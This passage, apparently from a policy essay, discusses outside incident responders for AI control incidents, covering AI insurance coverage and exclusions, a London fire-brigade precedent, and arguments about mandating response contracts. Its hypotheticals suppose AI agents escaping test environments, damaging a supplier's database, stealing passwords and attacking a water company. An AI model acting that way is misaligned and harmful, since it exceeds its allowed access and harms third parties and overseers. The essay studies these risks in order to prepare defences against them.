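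OpenAI also supports help for organisations that can't afford it. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with other companies, asked governments to fund cyber defence for services that lack staff or money and to coordinate response and recovery. OpenAI has also offered essential services $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support, including a pilot with MS-ISAC, which gives incident response support to thousands of American public bodies. This generous offer could protect many potential victims, but it is partly a way to distribute OpenAI's own products. If an OpenAI agent attacked a town's water company, the town would want a responder with no connection to OpenAI.

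### What AI insurance covers and excludes

Insurance could pay for responders, and an insurer could require a developer to keep a tested contract with them. A typical cyber policy covers forensic work, lawyers, breach notices and lost business after a security failure in the policyholder's own systems. It often also covers claims from people whose data an intruder took. If a developer's AI agent gets out of a test environment and damages a supplier's database, there may be no intruder, and the insurer may dispute that a security failure occurred. Some cyber insurers now state that their policies cover security failures caused by AI, but this does not help if the agent used access it was allowed to have.

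Specialised AI policies cover different losses. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and pays when a model does worse than an agreed standard. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims against businesses whose AI tools malfunction. These policies suit a bank with one chatbot, because the insurer can measure the chatbot's error rate. An unreleased agent with access to a network has no stable error rate, and its worst errors may be nothing like its usual ones.

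Other insurers have been withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Cyber policies also commonly exclude war and some attacks by states, and many do not pay regulators' fines. A developer should therefore ask its insurer in writing which costs the policy would cover in a specific control incident, such as an agent stealing a supplier's passwords during a test.

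Insurers worry about shared flaws, and response firms should too, because one faulty model could lead thousands of policyholders to file claims and seek help in the same week. Even an insurer with enough money to pay every claim might not find enough responders.

London's fire brigades are a partly encouraging precedent. Insurance companies ran their own brigades from the late seventeenth century, and in 1833 ten of them merged their brigades into one service. It worked fairly well until 1861, when a fire in warehouses on Tooley Street burned for two weeks, killed the service's chief and cost insurers around £2 million. The insurers then asked the government to take over, and a public brigade began work in 1866. Insurers could start a pool of responders for AI incidents, since they gain directly from smaller claims, but they may not want to keep paying for it after the first very large loss.

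### The case against a mandate

The best argument against a legal duty to have a contract is that companies will look for the cheapest one that passes inspection, as the walruses in BP's plan illustrate. Testing can prevent this in a way that better drafting won't. Once a year, a regulator could run the kind of unannounced test suggested above for retainers and publish the result after a delay long enough to protect security. Companies could still prepare for the test rather than for a real incident, so the regulator would have to vary the scenario and sometimes call from the victim's side.

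Smaller developers have reason to object to the cost. A fixed fee is harder on them than on Google, and large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes him as saying that the Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A company at the threshold for a large developer spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI development. A $200,000 share of a response team would be about 0.06 per cent of that, not counting staff time and drills. A pool could charge companies below the threshold according to how much computing they use in training, much as a ship's insurance depends on its size.

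A stronger objection is that standards would be premature. Nobody yet knows what a good AI response team looks like, and a rule written in 2027 might require skills or tools that are useless by 2029. It could also protect the first few licensed firms from better competitors. Lawmakers can reduce these risks by specifying results, such as "an outsider can read the complete logs within 12 hours", and letting developers choose the people and tools.

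A duty to retain outside responders could be phased in like the FRONTIER Act's duty to retain verifiers. Under that bill, very large developers would have at least a year to retain a verifier after the first licensed one has capacity to accept work, and the bill's sponsors want the government to report annually on the verifier market. The duty to retain responders could begin once a few teams have passed a realistic test. But investors would have less reason to fund those teams without a promised start date, so the law should set the tests and the timetable before anyone has to sign a contract.
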